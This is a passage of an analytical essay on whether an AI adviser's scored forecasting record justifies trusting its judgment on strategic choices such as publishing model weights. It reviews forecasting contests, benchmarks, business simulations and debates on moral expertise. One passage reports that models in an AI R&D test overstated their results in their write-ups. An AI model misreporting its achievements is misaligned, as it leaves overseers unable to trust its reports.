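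AI systems also did well in a third contest, the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and bots. In August 2026 they held five of the top ten places, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with a company that makes AI forecasters, but had written a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

### What the systems had to predict, and with what help

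Most of this record concerns the near future. According to Metaculus, the 297 scored questions in the spring contest were about events between January and May 2026. ForecastBench asks about events up to ten years away, but Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that only a fraction of the benchmark's questions have resolved, mostly those with the shortest horizons. Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it benefits when clients doubt AI forecasts, but its factual claims about the test are easy to check.

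ForecastBench gives equal weight to two kinds of questions. A computer generates "dataset" questions from series such as share prices and interest rates, while "market" questions come from forecasting websites. AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026, and Cassi's system has since ranked above them on market questions. The Forecasting Research Institute considers market questions the better test of humanlike skill because they often require judgment about novel, one-off events.

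Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that many of the questions are less novel than that suggests. The institute's own examples include whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup, and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Each event happens only once, but a forecaster can base most of a prediction on past match results or temperature records.

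For each market question, entrants also receive the probability that the website's users gave the event ten days before the forecasts were due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates the score a forecaster would get by submitting that probability unchanged. The scores below date from August 2026 and are on a scale from 0 to 100, where a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 50.

| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
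|---|---|
| The institute's own test models, without the market price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The institute's models did barely better than a coin flip when they weren't shown the price, and when they were shown it, they still did worse than they would have by copying it. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 scored significantly below the price they had seen, and none beat it by a statistically significant margin after a correction for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, with advantages over the price that would be significant if each were tested alone (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017).

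This objection does not undermine the finding of parity, because the superforecasters saw the prices too. One of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." A forecast close to the price also does not prove that a system copied it, since a good independent forecast would often be close too. The objection matters more to a board deciding whether to publish its model's weights, because no market has priced that question. An adviser that normally starts from a market price would have to work without one, and nobody has published how much accuracy Cassi's system would lose without market prices.

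### Forecasts that depend on a choice

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, takes it as settled that AI systems match or beat top humans on ordinary forecasting questions, and asks how their performance declines on other kinds. Alexander lists conditional forecasts first, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if the Democrats won the next election. Decision-makers need such forecasts. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that someone told that an event has a 20% chance of happening learns little about whether a particular action would change that chance.

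Several companies already sell conditional forecasts by AI. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions in about late 2025, they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, apparently because they partly misunderstood what a conditional question was. The experts Alexander consulted thought AI systems were still worse at such questions than top superforecasters but expected them to improve gradually. They would not guess whether the systems were better or worse than an average smart person. The institute is preparing a better test.

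Causal forecasts, the next item on Alexander's list, are harder because a correct conditional forecast can lead to the wrong decision. Suppose half of all new models are safe to publish and half are dangerous, with the following chances of serious misuse within three years.

| | If the company publishes | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Safe model | 2% | 1% |
| Dangerous model | 20% | 6% |

Publishing raises the risk in both rows. But suppose the company's testers can usually tell safe models from dangerous ones, so the board publishes 90% of the safe models and 10% of the dangerous ones. A forecaster who doesn't know the test results must estimate how likely misuse is if the board publishes, and how likely it is if the board doesn't.

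If it publishes: 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%

If it does not: 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 6% = 5.5%

Both answers are right and would score well over many such questions. They make publication look safer only because boards mostly publish safe models. A board that took them as advice and published without waiting for its testers would face an 11% risk of misuse, compared with 3.5% if it kept the weights.

The solution is to forecast each row separately. Alexander reports that experts propose doing this on a large scale by asking an AI system for a forecast under every combination of the circumstances that might matter. Ten yes-or-no circumstances make 1,024 combinations, which would exhaust a human team but take an AI system little compute. At least one company tries something similar, though no study has measured how well it works. The method also has the problem Shackle raised, because it covers only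 the circumstances somebody has thought to list.

The Forecasting Research Institute plans to test causal forecasts with *Freeciv*, a computer game about building civilizations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see how the outcome changes. That would show whether AI systems can tell causal questions from conditional ones. It would be weaker evidence about real governments and companies, because their responses don't follow a fixed program.

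Alexander also lists forecasts of AI progress itself, where both AI forecasters and people with strong general records have done badly. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems that year, and AI solved one within months. This weakness matters when deciding whether to publish a model's weights, because the harm a published model can do in three years depends partly on how good everyone else's models are by then, including the ones that defenders use.

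### How training can add to the skew

Developers improve language models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Someone or something has to judge which attempts succeeded. A program can do this instantly and at almost no cost for a mathematics problem with a known answer or code that must pass a set of tests, but no program can do the same for advice on whether to enter a market.

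Relying on checkable decisions can skew an AI adviser's record twice, first in training and then in testing. Imagine a model that makes the right choice in 70% of checkable decisions and 60% of uncheckable ones. Its developer trains it on tasks with automatic rewards, which raises the figures to 90% and 62%. The developer then tests the new model on checkable decisions and reports a gain of 20 points. A board that expected the same gain everywhere would put the model's accuracy on uncheckable decisions at 80%, when it is 62%.

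People also learn mainly from decisions with quick results, but unlike an AI system, a manager can't practise one kind of decision a million times in a month and no other kind.

The size of the effect depends on how much of what makes work good a program can check, and on whether skills learned from automatic rewards carry over to the rest. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied the first question in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*. They collected 317 million human judgments of 2.8 million texts, including which code a project accepted, which research papers won prizes and which short stories readers voted for. For each of 42 tasks, they tried to predict the judgments with three models. The first used only measurements that a program could make. The second could also use criteria stated in words, such as "every inference warranted", which a language model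 applied to each text. The third learned directly from the texts and judgments, so it could pick up qualities that nobody had put into words.

The researchers scored each model by how often it ranked the text people preferred above the one they passed over. Guessing would score 50%. For votes on short stories, the model with stated criteria scored 66.5% and the one trained directly scored 79.2%. The stated criteria therefore captured 57% of what was predictable (16.5 of the 29.2 points above guessing). In mathematics, coding, law and journalism, they generally captured at least 85%.

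Programs captured less, between 13% and 80% depending on the field. Even mathematics was not fully checkable in this sense, since a correct proof is a poor answer if the reader cannot follow it. On a mathematics question-and-answer website, automatic checks of correctness barely helped to predict which answers people accepted (55% at best), while stated criteria such as a brief, clear argument reached about 65%.

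These gaps affected which text each model would choose. When the two broader models picked different research papers as the most cited of a group, the directly trained one was right 4.4 times as often as the one with stated criteria. Spangher and colleagues also had both models rank new texts written by AI. The directly trained model's top-ranked text tended to score fairly well on the stated criteria, but the top-ranked text under those criteria scored less well with the directly trained model. A developer who rewarded a model only for meeting written criteria might therefore lose some of the unwritten qualities, though the researchers did not test this prediction by training a model that way.

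The study also measured what people preferred, which can differ from what works. Readers might vote for an exciting plan that would bankrupt a company. The study is good evidence that checklists leave out part of what people value in expert work, but it does not show whether the missing part makes strategic advice more successful.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 models trained to reason and found that most of those that did well at mathematics had not carried their gains over to other subjects. They then trained copies of a single model on mathematics alone. Copies trained by reinforcement learning also improved in other areas, while copies trained to imitate worked solutions often got worse in those areas.

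Training with automatic rewards can thus produce general skills, perhaps because a model trained on solutions it generates itself retains more of its earlier abilities. But the other areas in that study were subjects such as science questions, coding and planning, where researchers can also check most answers. The skills may or may not carry over to subjects where they can't.

### A battery company and thirty start-ups

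Allen and McDonald have some evidence on that last step. They gave 34 language models a business school simulation in which the player runs a battery company for eight rounds. At the start, an established technology brings in about 80% of revenue and a new one about 20%. The player divides the research budget between them. Allen and McDonald disguised the names so that the models could not recognize the exercise. They scored each run on total profit, total revenue and the new technology's revenue at the end, and compared the results with those of 249 business students.

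Early models such as GPT-4 did badly, but several from late 2024 and early 2025 beat the average student. Leading models from later in 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, did worse than the students, even though they were better than their predecessors at mathematics, science and coding. These later models earned high profits from the old technology but invested too little in the new one.

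Progress on checkable tasks went along with better strategy only up to a point. Allen and McDonald suggest that developers may have tuned the newer models for other tests in ways that made them worse at looking ahead. The pattern fits the worry about automatic rewards but does not prove it, because models differ in many ways besides their training rewards. The result also comes from one game with one set of payoffs. A model that favoured the old technology would have done well in a market where the new one failed, and the score depends on how much weight the researchers gave to growth. Much stronger models have appeared since.

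*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) reports a much better result from a different test. The researchers chose 30 American technology projects that were raising money on Kickstarter, a website where the public funds new products. All had launched after the models' training data ended, and nobody yet knew how much they would raise. Each language model predicted which project in every possible pair would raise more, with each pair presented in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons. The researchers also asked 346 managers and three trained investors to predict the same results.

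The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, put about 79% of pairs in the right order, compared with about 60% for the best human. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance, the model scored 0.74 and the people scored between 0.04 and 0.45. Neither averages of several forecasters nor teams of people and AI beat the best model.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was also among the models that did worse than the business students at running the battery company. Both tests deal with business strategy, yet the model was outstanding on the Kickstarter test and mediocre in the simulation. Part of the reason may be that the students were strong opponents, since they had been studying the subject the simulation teaches. But the tasks also differ in ways that matter to a board. On Kickstarter, the model judged finished proposals, and its opinion had no effect on the projects. In the simulation,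 it had to commit money in every round, and each choice changed its options in the next.

The Kickstarter test gives a clear result because fundraising ends soon and produces a number in dollars, which also makes it close to a checkable decision. Learning whether the products were any good, or whether the founders should have built something else, would take years and might be impossible. In *Can AI Do Strategy?*, Csaszar (2026) argues that AI can do strategy if people first make strategy verifiable, and that asking a language model for the company's next move is the wrong approach. An AI adviser may help a company a great deal with choices that can be broken into parts like the Kickstarter rankings, but its record provides no evidence of how well it handles the parts that can't be tested this way.

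### Problems that nobody has named

Advisers sometimes fail because they answer the question they were asked and miss a more important one. Suppose a buyer offers to acquire a company, gives it 48 hours to accept, and demands that it talk to no other buyer for 60 days. A junior analyst might calculate what the company is worth and compare that with the offer. An experienced one would ask why the buyer is in a hurry, and suspect that the buyer knows the company is worth more than the offer.

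*KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) tested language models on 223 professional problems of this sort, most of them based on real incidents. Each model was given the documents and told, for example, to prepare an assessment, with no hint that anything was unusual. To score above zero, it had to meet all five essential criteria, which mostly concerned spotting the underlying problem and avoiding the predictable wrong answer.

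The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 27.9% of the tasks it completed. On the tasks it failed, it still met about 60% of the criteria for thoroughness, so much of its failed work would have looked competent. According to Maloo, the models could explain the relevant ideas when asked directly. In one example, a company paid its programmers for finding faults, and the number found rose by 316%. Every model praised the scheme, and none noticed that in two thirds of cases the programmer who found the fault had also written the faulty code.

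The scoring makes the result look somewhat worse than it is, because a model passes a task only if it meets all five criteria. A model that met each criterion 77.5% of the time, independently, would pass only 28% of tasks. Maloo defends the strict rule by arguing that one fatal mistake can ruin otherwise good advice, which is often true. But without results from human professionals, we can't tell whether 28% is poor. Maloo also didn't repeat the tasks with hints, which would have shown whether the models failed to notice the problem or couldn't solve it. The models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do much better.

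The differences between kinds of task depend less on how strictly the tasks are scored. The eight best models together had a pass rate of 75% on research and technical work and 67% on financial analysis, but 25% on tasks where the other party was an adversary. A company that had tried such a model only on research and finance would have had little warning of its weakness against adversaries. Good Judgment describes a similar weakness in forecasting, where AI systems that answer questions well have struggled to work out which questions to ask. In its trials, the systems sometimes presupposed data that did not exist.

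KWBench measures agreement with experts, because nobody knows how most of the situations would have turned out under different advice. Agreement with experts is a reasonable substitute for known outcomes when the experts agree that something is a mistake, but not when they are divided, as they are on the question about the weights.

Language models also tend to recommend whatever strategy is in fashion, a weakness that a March 2026 study in *Harvard Business Review* called "trendslop". Fashionable advice suits some companies, so an adviser who gave it to every company could build a respectable record in ordinary times. But a board facing an unusual decision needs advice that accounts for what makes the decision unusual.

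### Choosing experiments and inventing methods

AI research is a useful comparison because its experiments have measurable results, but deciding what to try takes judgment that researchers find hard to explain. Two tests from October 2026 gave very different results.

Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same separate coding agent ran the experiments throughout. This separated the choice of experiments from the skill of carrying them out. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, and Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task. AI systems' efficiency on these tasks had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

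In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one human researchers had recently developed, which the models had not seen. Each spent thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

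Some of the gap between the two tests comes from the standard of comparison. The experts in *TasteVal* had to work on the tasks they were given, whereas the method in Epoch's test had already succeeded. If only one serious attempt in fifty produces a method that good, nearly all human researchers given the same assignment would fail too. The tests also used different models, so comparing their scores directly would be unfair.

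Choosing experiments also differs from inventing a method. A researcher choosing experiments can learn from each result what to try next. Inventing a method requires an idea that may not resemble anything tried so far, and experiments can test that idea only after somebody has had it. An AI system could be excellent at narrowing down possibilities and poor at coming up with new ones.

Both tests produced measurable results, so checkability cannot explain this gap. Skill may therefore drop even in checkable work when the task changes from choosing well to finding something new. A board deciding whether to publish its model's weights may need both abilities. An adviser might compare publishing with withholding very well but never think of a better third option.

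The models in Epoch's test also overstated their results in their write-ups. Even a sincere adviser can do this by misjudging how much it has achieved. Epoch could correct the exaggeration by measuring each new method against the human one, but the board will have no comparable check.

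## When a good record is still a reason for trust

The board deciding whether to publish its model's weights would be wrong to ignore its adviser's 400 answers. A good record alone can't establish a minimum or maximum for how often the adviser is right about such choices, but it can give the board reason to think the adviser's judgment about them is more likely to be good than it seemed before. How much more likely depends on assumptions that have to come from outside the record.

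### Ruling out poor advisers

Suppose that before seeing any results, the board gives a 30% chance that the adviser has generally good judgment, a 30% chance that its judgment is good only on checkable decisions, and a 40% chance that its judgment is poor on everything. An adviser with either kind of good judgment would have a 90% chance of building a good record, and a poor adviser would have a 5% chance. To update on a good record, the board multiplies each starting probability by the matching chance of a good record, then divides each product by the sum of all three (56%). For a bad record, it does the same with the chances of a bad record (10%, 10% and 95%).

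| The adviser's judgment | Before any results | After a good record | After a bad record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generally good | 30% | 48% | 7% |
| Good only on checkable decisions | 30% | 48% | 7% |
| Poor | 40% | 4% | 86% |

A good record nearly rules out the poor adviser and raises the chance of generally good judgment from 30% to 48%. But the odds between general and narrow good judgment remain even, because both kinds of adviser were equally likely to produce this record. Another thousand good answers would not change those odds, so the chance of generally good judgment could rise only to 50%, even if the record ruled out poor advisers completely.

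A bad record cuts the chance that an adviser has good strategic judgment from 30% to 7%, so the board can reasonably screen out advisers with bad records. The 7% figure assumes that nobody is poor at checkable decisions but good at strategic ones, though such advisers may exist. Huang points out in *Track Records* that a top scientist who cares only about extremely difficult questions may have a worse record than less able colleagues. If 5% of advisers were good only at strategy, and the share of advisers poor at both fell to 35%, a bad record would cut the chance of good strategic judgment from 35% to about 18%. The board should still usually prefer another candidate if it has one, provided that it scored all of them on equally hard questions.

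The board needs evidence that an adviser with generally good judgment is more likely to produce than one whose good judgment is narrow, or the reverse. Suppose a generally good adviser has an 80% chance of passing a test on unfamiliar decisions, a narrowly good one 30% and a poor one 10%. An adviser with a good record who also passed this test would have a 72% chance of having generally good judgment. A harder test wouldn't help the board distinguish the two kinds of good adviser if both were equally likely to pass it.

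The starting probabilities matter just as much. If the board had begun with a 50% chance of generally good judgment and a 10% chance of the narrow kind, it would have been 80% confident in the adviser's general judgment after the same 400 answers. The board therefore needs to know how often advisers who are good at checkable decisions are also good at those that can't be checked, and it can learn something about this from other advisers.

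### Whether abilities go together

Archaeologists once dismissed the idea that people had settled the Americas before the Clovis culture, but it is now probably the accepted view. *The General Factor Of Correctness* (2015) half-jokingly suggests that people who want sound economic advice without learning economics should find the economists who believed this when it was unpopular, and invest where they say. If reasoning ability exists, people who can sort through conflicting claims about ancient settlement should also be able to do so for markets.

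One correct unpopular belief, like one famous correct prediction, is weak evidence of good judgment. But the underlying argument does not depend on that example. Its premises are that people who do well on one task tend to do well on others, that a shared ability explains this, and that strategic judgment draws on the same ability.

The first premise is well supported for AI systems. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks, or standard tests, rank the same models. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones, the median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks of the same type, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different types. If scores are roughly bell-shaped, a correlation of 0.68 means that whichever of two models scores higher on one test also scores higher on the other about 75% of the time.

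Researchers can summarize this pattern with a general factor, the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation among models. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, it accounted for about half the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks, and *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reported 79.4% for recent leading models. The figure for human intelligence tests is usually 40–60%, according to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026).

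These figures are high partly because newer models are better at almost everything. Imagine three models from 2023 that score 20, 25 and 30 in mathematics and 30, 25 and 20 in law, and three from 2026 that score 80, 85 and 90 in mathematics and 90, 85 and 80 in law. Within each year, the better a model is at mathematics, the worse it is at law, but across all six models the correlation between the two subjects is 0.96. Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates inflates its figures in this way. A board choosing between two current models should therefore expect less agreement between tests than the published correlations suggest.

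The general factor may also be weakening. Krakauer found that it explained 92% of the variation among models released in the year to March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024, when developers began to specialize models in reasoning. This is weak evidence, because the samples contained only eight and four models.

The second premise, that a shared ability explains the pattern, is harder to establish. Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same scores. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers work on each separately. Epoch AI found a little evidence for the contingent world in a second, smaller pattern in the scores, though it was only borderline significant. Anthropic's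 Claude models did relatively well at operating computers and carrying out long tasks but relatively badly at vision and advanced mathematics, which fits the company's focus on coding.

The board should care a great deal whether one ability drives performance on every task or each ability needs separate work. In the first case, strategic judgment probably improves along with benchmark scores, but in the second it could stay the same while every published score rises.

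The third premise, about strategy, has the least support because a general factor can include only tasks that somebody has scored. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) calls tasks "fuzzy" when they lack clear criteria and human judgment on them is systematically flawed, such as deciding which research directions to pursue. Nobody can calculate how closely skill at these tasks correlates with the general factor without trustworthy scores for them.

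Researchers could study the question gradually by checking whether correlations fall as tasks become harder to score. The drop from 0.79 to 0.68 between types of benchmark is modest, which is mildly encouraging. Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that they have not trained for, but notes that outsiders don't know what the models trained on. In the battery company simulation, which came close to such a test, the models that were better at mathematics and coding did worse than some of their predecessors. This was only one game, but such results should be rare if there is a strong ability shared across tasks.

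Even if every model's rank in strategy matched its rank in mathematics, the board would know only which model to consult. The best model might still be wrong about most strategic choices.

### Trusting claims that nobody can check yet

Boards rely on lawyers and engineers whose claims they cannot judge, so being unable to check a claim is not enough reason to reject it. In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman explained how a novice could reasonably trust such an expert. He called a claim "esoteric" for people who cannot judge it and "exoteric" for people who can, and observed that the same claim can change from one to the other. A patient who cannot tell which of thousands of medicines will help can tell a month later that the one the doctor chose has worked. If the doctor keeps choosing medicines that work, luck becomes a poor explanation. The patient can infer that the doctor has knowledge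 and methods most people lack, and can trust the next prescription before seeing its effects.

This argument is more demanding than the one from common ability, because it holds only if the doctor uses the same knowledge and methods for the next prescription. It would not justify trusting the doctor's views on hospital funding. The board can apply the same standard to each part of the advice about the weights.

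| Part of the advice | Scored forecasts that used similar methods | Support from the record |
|---|---|---|
| How quickly outsiders could remove the model's safeguards | Software attacks and patches | Good |
| Whether the legislature will restrict such models within a year | The fate of other bills | Good |
| How criminals will use abilities that no earlier model had | Very few | Weak |
| Whether misuse will be more likely if the company publishes | Comparisons with a control group, as for the patch | Weak |
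| Whether the benefits justify the risk | None | None |

Before it decides, the board can even turn the claim about safeguards into one that people without technical expertise can check. Its engineers can try to remove the safeguards from a private copy of the model and record how long it takes. If the adviser estimated two days and the engineers need three weeks, the board has evidence that the safeguards are harder to remove than the adviser thought, and that the adviser's other estimates may be wrong too.

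The board may not know what methods the adviser used. Two forecasts about legislation can look alike even if one came from studying the legislators and the other from copying a betting market. The adviser can explain its reasoning, but even a sincere explanation could be mistaken. In the 2026 exchange on AI and strategy that includes Csaszar's essay, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman cites a growing body of research showing that language models' explanations of their reasoning are fragile. The board should therefore give more weight to successes the adviser achieved when it could not have used the suspected shortcut.

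It might also check whether several advisers agree. Their agreement adds nothing if one always copies another, because they would agree even if the answer were wrong. Even advisers who form some of their own opinions can cause problems by learning from those with the best records. Huang simulated scientists estimating how often a coin lands heads, with everyone's past predictions scored correctly and made public. In one version, the scientists used the scores to rate one another but formed their own beliefs. In another, they also moved their beliefs towards those of colleagues with the best records. The scientists in the second version were less accurate, and as a community they were worse at recognizing their most accurate members, because they settled too early on the opinions of a few.

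Track records are still useful despite Huang's result, since the scientists who used them only for rating did better. The result suggests that a board should score advisers on forecasts they made independently. Independent forecasts are hard to get from AI systems that have learned from much of the same text and see the same market prices.

### Separating facts from values

No method in the adviser's record can show that the benefits of publication justify the risk, because the board would first have to know which trade-offs are right. *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* (Sherman, 2014) explains the philosopher Sarah McGrath's 2008 argument that we have no way to identify moral experts on disputed questions. People can test a weather forecaster against the weather, but moral judgment has no "independent check, one not itself subject to significant controversy". McGrath allows that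 moral experts may exist, but a board that picked an adviser for giving the right moral answers would have to rely on its own disputed view of what those answers are.

McGrath's *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) concerns people who adopt a moral belief only because somebody else holds it. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* illustrates when deference becomes suspicious. John wants to give to whichever charity saves the most lives per dollar, and asks a friend who works in the field which one does. John can reasonably rely on the answer, because he chose the aim and the friend supplied a fact. But it would be odd for him to believe that eating meat is permissible just because the friend said so.

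The board can follow John's example by asking its adviser for probabilities and supplying the aims itself. In the earlier example, the adviser put the risk of serious misuse at 10% with publication and 4% without, so publication adds 6 percentage points of risk. A director who wants the greatest expected benefit should vote to publish if the benefits are worth more than 6% of the harm serious misuse would cause.

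The adviser's figures could be wrong, so suppose the added risk could be anywhere from 3 to 12 points. The dividing line would then be between 8 and 33 times. Whatever the exact figure, a director who considers misuse 5 times as bad as the benefits are good should vote to publish, and one who considers it 50 times as bad should vote against. Only directors whose ratios are between 8 and 33 need a more exact estimate from the adviser. If most of the board is outside that range, nearly all the remaining disagreement is about values, and a better forecaster would not settle it. The adviser's skill matters a great deal if most directors are inside the range.

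Facts and values do not always separate this neatly. Somebody has to decide what counts as serious misuse, and whether a benefit to foreign hospitals counts as much as one at home. An adviser that makes those decisions without mentioning them puts its own values into what looks like a forecast. The board can prevent much of this by writing the definitions first, as it would resolution criteria. But it cannot define consequences nobody has thought of, so the adviser must sometimes judge which new facts are important enough to raise.

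An adviser may also help people apply values they already hold. In another example from *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, John believes a paper should be graded on its merits but is angry with the student who wrote it, so he asks a colleague to suggest the grade. Similarly, the directors might have agreed never to release a model that substantially helps criminals, but stand to make a fortune from releasing this one. An adviser with no financial interest could apply their rule more fairly than they would.

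Sherman argues that even if we cannot identify moral experts, we can sometimes tell that one side of a dispute is more likely to be mistaken, because it relies on false information or has something to gain. Abolitionists could reasonably suspect that money from the slave trade had distorted their opponents' judgment, since financial interests distort judgment on other subjects too. McGrath accepted that example but doubted that any current controversy is so one-sided. The board should also ask who trained its adviser, because an adviser trained by the company may have learned the directors' bias.

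### Compared with human advisers

If the board dismisses the AI adviser for lacking a record on strategic choices, it will have to rely on people who lack one too. None of its directors or consultants has a long series of scored decisions about releasing models with new abilities. Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School argues in the exchange with Csaszar for comparing AI with human experts rather than with a perfect reasoner. He cites a study in which experienced dentists looking for disease had a false-positive rate of about 31% and a false-negative rate of about 49%. Boards also tend to choose human advisers by reputation, and a column in Project Syndicate describes sceptics who suspect the most famous experts may be less accurate than others.

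The same record can be stronger evidence of generally good judgment when it belongs to a person. Hullman notes that a language model's knowledge does not necessarily transfer between related tasks as people expect a human's to. For example, a model may define a concept accurately but struggle to apply it to examples. Suppose the board thinks that people who are good at checkable decisions are three times as likely to have generally good judgment as the narrow kind. Before seeing a human adviser's record, it might put the chances at 45% for generally good judgment, 15% for the narrow kind and 40% for poor judgment. A good record would raise the chance of generally good judgment to 72%, compared with 48% for the AI system.

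Few human advisers have 400 scored answers, though, and the estimate for one with no scored record would stay at 45%. On these figures, the AI system with a good record is slightly more likely than that person to have generally good judgment. The numbers are invented, but a board that dismisses the AI system needs either to believe that human skill transfers much better or to have other evidence in the person's favour.

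Human and AI advisers also differ in ways that accuracy does not measure. If fifty companies consult the same AI system, one mistake about what criminals can do could lead all fifty to publish. Aaron Chatterji, another contributor to the exchange, argues that a human will need to be accountable for whether a strategy succeeds. Accountability gives the directors a reason to examine the advice carefully, but doesn't make them better at judging it.

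Combining people with AI is not automatically safer either. In an experiment with the Boston Consulting Group that Lakhani helped run, consultants using GPT-4, a model from 2023, did 40% better on tasks within its abilities and 20% worse on tasks outside them. James Evans, a sociologist in the same exchange, reports that people who received one credible-sounding AI recommendation felt confident but were poor at telling true information from false. They did better when they watched AI systems argue for opposing sides. A board might therefore ask one system for the best case for publishing and another for the best case against.

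The comparison with people shows, at most, that the AI adviser deserves as much influence as a human one. It doesn't show that either deserves enough influence to justify publishing the weights. When the directors have only weak evidence that anyone's judgment is good on such a choice, they have a further reason to prefer the option they can reverse, which is to withhold the weights for now.

### Whether strategy can be made verifiable

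Much of this uncertainty would disappear if researchers could score strategic advice directly. At a conference in August 2025, seven scholars debated whether AI can do strategy, and *Strategy Science* published their essays in March 2026.

A chess program can learn from the result of each game. Csaszar thinks strategy lacks a comparable signal mainly because researchers have not built one, and proposes three kinds of measurement. Models could be tested on predicting outcomes they have not seen, such as how a product launch will go or how share prices will react to an announcement. Experts could compare plans written by AI and by people. Researchers could also test models for abilities that a chief executive needs, such as reasoning about causes and about what would have happened otherwise. An AI system could then make up for imperfect judgment by generating and comparing millions of plans,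 as chess programs make up for rough evaluations of positions by searching billions of moves.

Teppo Felin disagrees, arguing that AI systems learn what has usually worked, while strategy depends on seeing value that others have missed. An AI system trained on everything written by 1633 would have reported that Galileo was wrong about the Earth moving round the Sun. Felin's best evidence is Maxime Bonelli's study of venture capitalists, who invest in young companies. Those who adopted machine learning and similar tools invested more in companies that resembled past successes. They became better at predicting familiar kinds of success, but less likely to back the unusual companies that became rare, enormous successes.

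This could mislead a board that relies on a record. Suppose one fund puts $1 million into each of 100 familiar companies, and 40 of them return $3 million each, for a total of $120 million. Another puts the same amount into 100 unusual companies. Nine return $3 million each and one returns $200 million, for a total of $227 million. The second fund made far more money with a quarter as many successes, but an adviser scored on how often its picks succeed would learn to recommend the first fund's strategy. Scoring by money earned would fix this in principle, but the result would depend on one company in a hundred, so it would take a very long record to distinguish skill from luck.

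Felin goes too far in claiming that AI cannot produce anything genuinely new. In 2026 it solved open mathematics problems whose solutions were not in its training data. Lakhani also replies that most innovation combines existing knowledge, as when the Wright brothers built on thirty years of other people's research into flight. But nobody can check a new strategy before acting on it the way mathematicians can check a new proof. Felin could therefore be wrong about AI in general and still be right that its success elsewhere is weak evidence of how well it would make large strategic choices.

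The two also disagree about what experts' ratings can measure. Csaszar cites a study in which experienced investors preferred business plans written by a language model to those that entrepreneurs submitted to a leading start-up programme. Felin cites research by Luca Gius in which disagreement among start-up judges best predicted success. If that holds widely, training an AI system to write plans that most experts like could steer it away from the best ones. Researchers could keep each judge's rating instead of averaging them, but they would still need results to learn which disagreements were promising.

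Hullman, whose position is between the two, says a company may have enough past results for an AI system to learn what works in routine strategy, such as marketing campaigns. For larger decisions that depend on innovation, Hullman says it is unclear what a correct answer to learn from would look like. Mari Sako adds that someone taking an exam is given the problem, whereas a strategist has to decide what it is. Both objections apply to the weights. Csaszar's measurements could test whether an adviser predicts downloads or reasons well about causes, but they could not show what would have happened if the board had chosen the option it rejected.

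The disagreement is narrower in practice than it first appears. In the special issue's introduction, Csaszar and co-authors predict that AI will enter strategy where its performance is easiest to measure rather than where the reasoning is deepest. Csaszar's essay recommends using AI where people can verify outcomes quickly, and keeping human oversight where the stakes are high and feedback is weak. By that rule, even the most optimistic contributor would leave the decision about the weights under human control, though the humans would have no better record on such decisions than the AI.

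## Ways to test judgment that the record never covered

Before it decides about the weights, the board can supplement the 400 scored answers by giving its adviser tests that resemble the decision more closely than bills and patches do. Late results, poorly understood causes and disputed aims keep most strategic choices out of the record. Each test that researchers have proposed deals with some of these obstacles but not all.

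### Replaying the past

A board that cannot wait twenty years for a result can test an adviser on a decision somebody made twenty years ago. The board gives the adviser only the information available at the time, asks for a forecast or recommendation, and compares the answer with what happened. Forecasters call this pastcasting or backtesting. Because the outcome is already known, the board can test judgment over a period closer to that of a strategic choice.

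It is difficult to keep the answer from the adviser being tested. *HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways in which it can leak. An AI system that searches the internet may find reports written after the event, and one that doesn't search may still have read about the event in training. A model that names Argentina today as the winner of the 2022 World Cup is recalling the result rather than predicting it.

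Ye and colleagues prevented the first leak by giving models a frozen archive of about 18 million Reddit posts and comments. For each of 216 questions from the betting site Polymarket, the models could read only what users had posted before a cutoff, usually the day before betting closed. Access to the archive improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models, in the best case from 0.234 to 0.179. It helped when Reddit users had already discussed what would decide the event, but made forecasts worse when they had only speculated.

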